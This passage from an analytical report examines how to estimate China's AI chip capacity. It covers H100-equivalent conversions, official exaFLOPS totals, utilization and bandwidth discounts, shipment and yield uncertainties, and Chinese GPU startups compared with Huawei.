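The last four chips have almost the same TPP, but their bandwidths differ by a factor of five. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share the same computing die. Counting capacity by rated peak makes them look identical, although Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work that needs more bandwidth.

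The choice of unit changes national comparisons too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output, counting only what it could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, would be roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's by arithmetic performance and 1.4% by memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the US lead, leaving the US with between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power, depending on Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt FP4.

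### China's official totals

Chinese officials publish a national total in exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a million TFLOPS). The industry ministry put it at 2,185 exaFLOPS in July 2026, according to the Digital China Summit (2026). According to Xinhua, this figure is for FP16 at the end of June and is up 177% from a year earlier. Dividing it by the H100's 989 TFLOPS gives about 2.2 million H100s.

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an earlier total from the National Data Administration, 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 exaFLOPS, or the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s if it also refers to FP16. ChinaTalk's estimate, without the chips abroad, is 1.8 million. The two totals are close enough to suggest that both are sums of ratings.

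The growth between the two official totals fits that reading. The second total is 595 exaFLOPS higher than the first, and suppliers shipped about 2 million accelerators in China in the six months between them. That is roughly 300 TFLOPS per chip, a believable average rating for a mix of H20s, Huawei's Ascends and weaker chips. A total adjusted for ordinary utilization would have grown far less. The comparison is rough because different agencies produced the two totals and some chips take months to reach a data centre.

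The officials don't mention correcting for idle capacity, though doing so probably matters. A 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology lists scattered and mixed hardware, network bottlenecks and a mismatch between supply and demand as growing constraints on the industry.

| Measure | Rated peak | Memory | Software | Idle or broken chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
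| Epoch AI's H100-equivalents | Yes | Separate count by bandwidth | No correction | No correction |
| ChinaTalk's H100-equivalents | Yes | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Yes | Lists bandwidth separately | Cites one measured speed | Not found |
| US export rules (TPP) | Yes | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Chinese official totals | Probably | Not found | Not found | Not found |

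### A discount in four steps

An analyst who wants usable computing power instead of ratings can apply this formula:

H100-equivalents = working units × (rated dense peak ÷ H100's peak at the same precision) × (utilization on this chip ÷ utilization on the H100) × share of time in service

1. **Working units.** Count the cards in use, leaving out those that have failed or are still in a warehouse. Counts of production tend to be too high. Moore Threads had 3.55 billion yuan of inventory in mid-2026, about twice its revenue for the half-year, according to 智械岛 (2026), in *国产GPU的“信创替补”时代结束了*.
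2. **Rated dense peak.** Divide BF16 by BF16 or FP8 by FP8, and never a sparse rating by a dense one. If the vendor doesn't state the format, calculate both possibilities.
3. **Relative utilization.** Take both figures from the same kind of model, with a similar number of chips and software of about the same age.
4. **Time in service.** Multiply by the share of time the cards spend on useful work. Moore Threads reports over 90% for its 10,000-card cluster. An official Chinese task list, 算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单, sets a 2026 target of at least 95% on 10,000 cards.

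The third step uses a ratio of MFUs because the H100 also falls short of its peak. Dividing the C550's MFU of 23.4% by the A800's 25.8% gives about 0.91, so the fair discount is 9%. Multiplying the C550's rating by 23.4% alone would discount it by 77% and make 10,000 C550s worth only about 660 H100s. The same method would make 10,000 H100s running at 41% worth only 4,100 H100s.

The fourth step, adjusting for the share of time in service, is needed to estimate how much work a Chinese cluster can do. In a comparison with an Nvidia cluster, an analyst should adjust both, because Meta's H100s also lost up to a tenth of their time during the training of Llama 3. The two adjustments may largely cancel out.

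### Three answers for 10,000 cards

The available measurements imply very different discounts. The table applies three of these discounts to 10,000 cards that are in service 90% of the time. The third column uses a rating of 500 TFLOPS at BF16 for every chip to isolate the effect of utilization, and the last column uses each chip's own rating.

| Calibration | Utilization ratio | H100-equivalents at 500 TFLOPS per card | H100-equivalents at the chip's own rating |
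|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 1.00 | 4,550 | – |
| MetaX's C550 against the A800 | 0.91 | 4,130 | 2,310 |
| Moore Threads' claims for the S5000 | 1.46 | 6,660 | 6,660 |
| A memory-starved chip at 12% of its rating | 0.29 | 1,330 | 1,360 |

The highest estimate is five times the lowest, even though the rating is the same. The S5000's ratio of 1.46 is its MFU of 60% divided by the H100's 41%, so applying it raises the estimate. If Moore Threads counted recomputed work as useful, the card's MFU without that work would be 45%, and the estimate would fall to about 5,000.

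MetaX's row has the opposite problem, because the comparison chip was an A800 but the result is expressed in H100s. The figure of 2,310 assumes that both Nvidia chips reach the same share of their peak performance. In the large runs by ByteDance and Meta, A100s reached about 55% of peak and H100s about 41%. Applying that ratio would raise the C550's result to 3,100. The choice of reference chip can therefore change the result by a third, more than the 9% discount does.

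The 12% in the last row comes from a 32 GB chip training a 100-billion-parameter model, so it is probably far too low for smaller models.

Comparing ratings at different precisions can distort the estimate more than all of this. If an analyst took the S5000's 1,000 TFLOPS for a 16-bit rating and divided it by the H100's 989, the estimate would rise from 6,660 to 13,300. Each S5000 would then appear faster than an H100, which even Moore Threads doesn't claim for training. The opposite mistake, dividing the S5000's 16-bit rating of 500 by the H100's FP8 peak, gives 3,330, a quarter of the inflated figure.

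### Training, prefill and decode

One discount per chip is too few, because training, prefill and decode strain different parts of it. For decode, the formula should use memory bandwidth:

decode equivalents = working units × (memory bandwidth ÷ 3.35 TB/s) × (share of bandwidth reached on this chip ÷ share reached on the H100) × share of time in service

The S5000 has at least some evidence for each use. These estimates are for 10,000 cards before any loss of time:

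| Use | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | 5,060 | Inferred BF16 peak |
| Training | 7,400 | Moore Threads' claims |
| Prefill | 3,700 to 9,900 | Claimed lead over an unnamed chip, probably the H20; SiliconFlow test against DeepSeek's H800s |
| Decode | 4,800 to 5,400 | Memory bandwidth; SiliconFlow test against DeepSeek's H800s |

The upper figures for prefill and decode are generous, because most differences in test conditions favoured the S5000. If the cards spent half their time on training and half on decode, they would match about 6,100 to 6,400 H100s. Biren's BR104 has arithmetic throughput that suits prefill, but its memory bandwidth would limit 10,000 cards to the decode speed of about 2,400 H100s.

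Good inference results also don't guarantee that a chip can train a model. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascends, even with Huawei engineers present, and went back to Nvidia, so the right training factor for that job was zero.

### Early and mature software

The date of a measurement matters almost as much as the workload. The institute cites a SemiAnalysis test in which each GPU in an Nvidia system served 1,920 tokens per second with one inference program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed per user. If a Chinese chip's result came from mature software and Nvidia's from the slower program, the Chinese chip would look almost five times as good next to Nvidia's as it should.

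An analyst should therefore keep two discount factors for each use. The early factor would come from results with public software in the weeks after a model's release. SemiAnalysis collects such results, running each chip with publicly available software however badly it performs. It has also analysed the Ascend 950DT running DeepSeek V4 on release day. The mature factor would come from results on a model that both vendors have had months to tune.

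The current and mature factors may be similar for MetaX's C550, which came fairly close to the speed of Nvidia's A100 and A800 even with some immature kernels. The mature factor is harder to guess for the chip that is short of memory, because better scheduling would help but can't add memory.

### The case for using ratings alone

One decent argument against discounting at all is that software keeps improving, so a discount from 2025 may be wrong for a cluster in 2027. Eastmoney's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) reports that Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm, says software used to be the main obstacle for Ascend and that the gap with Nvidia has narrowed greatly. Liao has an interest in saying so, but DeepSeek released open-source components for Ascend in September 2026, which other users can build on.

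Buyers also choose work that suits their chips. Nobody who had a choice would train a 100-billion-parameter model on 32 GB cards, so testing the cards on that job understates how useful they are to their owners. Huawei has gone further and designed the 950PR for one stage of inference, prefill. The benefit of matching chips to work is limited, however, because a country whose chips suit only prefill still needs other chips for decode.

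The published tests are also old and few. The HETHUB results date from 2024 and the 12% figure from 2025. Applying one chip's ratio to another could be worse than applying none, because the three calibrations differ on whether the number should go up or down.

But leaving out the discount also amounts to choosing a ratio, namely 1, and most of the measured ratios are lower:

- 0.51 to 0.80 for the four non-Nvidia chips in HETHUB, including AMD's
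- about 0.78 for Huawei's 910C in inference
- about 0.81 for Biren's BR104 on ResNet-50
- 0.91 for MetaX's C550 in training

The S5000's ratios above 1 all come from Moore Threads' own claims or from its test with SiliconFlow. For a chip that nobody has measured, a default ratio of about 0.75, with a range of 0.5 to 1, would fit the list. A chip with very little memory needs a lower range for large models. Analysts should show the undiscounted total beside the discounted one.

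### Shipments and yields

The number of chips is uncertain too. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, including about 812,000 from Huawei. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies 0.9 million in 2025. IDC's count is 1.8 times as large, partly because DIGITIMES counts only high-end accelerators. Estimates for Huawei alone agree more closely, with Epoch's at 800,000 for 2025.

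Counts for the startups are less consistent. The table sets ChinaTalk's cumulative estimates, which run to about mid-2025, beside IDC's later figures. The fourth column shows the 8-bit rating implied by ChinaTalk's conversion:

| Company | Units to about mid-2025 | H100-equivalents | Implied 8-bit rating (TOPS) | IDC's later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 371 | not found |
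| Iluvatar CoreX | 53,000 | 9,600 | 358 | about 50,000 in 2025 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | 481 | about 66,000 in 2025 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 297 | 50,000 to 70,000 in the first half of 2026 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | 380 | not found |
| Total | 195,000 | 36,700 | – | – |

The IDC and ChinaTalk counts for MetaX can both be right only if the company shipped at least 41,000 cards in the second half of 2025, well over its total up to then. That is possible, but IDC may also be counting cheaper inference cards that ChinaTalk left out.

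The implied ratings also need checking. The rating for MetaX corresponds to about 240 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which is nearly twice the doubtful 128 TFLOPS that an unofficial database lists for the C500 and not far below the 280 TFLOPS implied by the C550's training results. The rating for Biren is less than 40% of the BR104's 1,024 TOPS, so ChinaTalk may be assuming a slower product than the chips Biren presented in 2022.

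The range for Moore Threads combines two reports on the same IDC data. Eastmoney lists the company after Hygon among four that each shipped 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Hygon had 3% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), or at most about 70,000 chips.

Even with an exact count, we wouldn't know which cards Moore Threads sold. If they were all S5000s, they would equal 25,000 to 35,000 H100s by rating, but if they were all S4000s, only 5,000 to 7,000. The company's half-year revenue of 1.736 billion yuan works out to at most 35,000 yuan per card, less than Shanghai University paid for a single MetaX N260, so many of the cards were probably not flagships. iFeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC also didn't specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include the B200 and B300.

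IDC's breakdown of shipments by chip type puts a rough upper limit on how many GPUs the startups shipped. CNFOL's *国产AI芯片份额攀升 市场竞争转向系统级能力* (2026), a promotional article that cites the data, reports shipments of 991,000 GPUs and 1.016 million other accelerators in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the GPUs, which leaves about 313,000 for all other GPU makers, including AMD. Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX together must have shipped fewer than that if IDC classes all their chips as GPUs.

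Estimates that start from factory output depend on yield, the share of dies that work. 智械岛 reports that yields at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had just passed 50% in 2025. It estimates that supply will reach about 2.6 million AI chips a year by the end of 2026, against demand of 4.2 million. But its explanation begins with 500 to 600 chips per wafer, which is realistic only for small dies such as those in phones. Epoch AI gives the size of the dies in Huawei's 950 as 400 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most about 176 dies of that size, and each 950 needs two.

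Yield also falls quickly as dies get bigger. If defects are spread evenly, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch's example, a process that yields 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield about 35% at 400 square millimetres and 12% at 800. An analyst who assumed a 50% yield for the 400-square-millimetre die would overestimate output by about 40%. The error may be smaller in practice, because makers can switch off faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory can limit output even when there are plenty of good dies.

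Suppose the estimate of a company's shipments could be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, and the utilization ratio used for the discount by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2, and shipments contribute the larger part. This comparison holds only if someone has measured the chip or one much like it. Without a measurement, the fivefold range in the worked example is larger than any disagreement over shipments. Not knowing which model a company sold can cause an equally large error.

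### The startups beside Huawei

Discounting the startups' ratings doesn't change the national total very much yet. In ChinaTalk's count, the five startups account for about 37,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies had produced, or 4%. Huawei accounts for about 700,000, or 78%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database that at launch covered Huawei and four American companies but none of the startups. That omission was small compared with the other uncertainties.

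Halving the startups' figure would lower the domestic total by 2%. Applying the 910C's inference ratio of 0.78 to all of Huawei's chips would remove about 154,000 H100-equivalents, four times the startups' total. ChinaTalk's 90% range for domestic chips runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million, a spread about 15 times the startups' total.

Their share has probably grown since mid-2025. Global Times reports that Moore Threads is selling the S5000 on a large scale, and that Enflame expected its revenue for the first half of 2026 to rise by 259% to 289%. But Huawei is growing too. It shipped 572,000 chips in that half-year, equivalent to about 336,000 H100s at the average rating Epoch expects for 2026. Even if every card Moore Threads shipped was an S5000, it added only 7% to 10% as much rated capacity as Huawei.

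Revenue shows a similar pattern. TMTPost's *国产AI芯片大卖，上半年谁真正赚到了钱？* puts the combined first-half revenue of seven listed Chinese AI chip companies, excluding Huawei, at about 21.46 billion yuan. Moore Threads earned 8% of that and Cambricon 28%.

Limited factory capacity may keep the startups small for some time. 智械岛 estimates that Huawei has about 43% of the capacity and Cambricon 9% to 11%, with more than ten other companies competing for the rest. ChinaTalk considers the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question, so better tests of its Ascend chips would improve an estimate of the national total more than better tests of any startup's chip.
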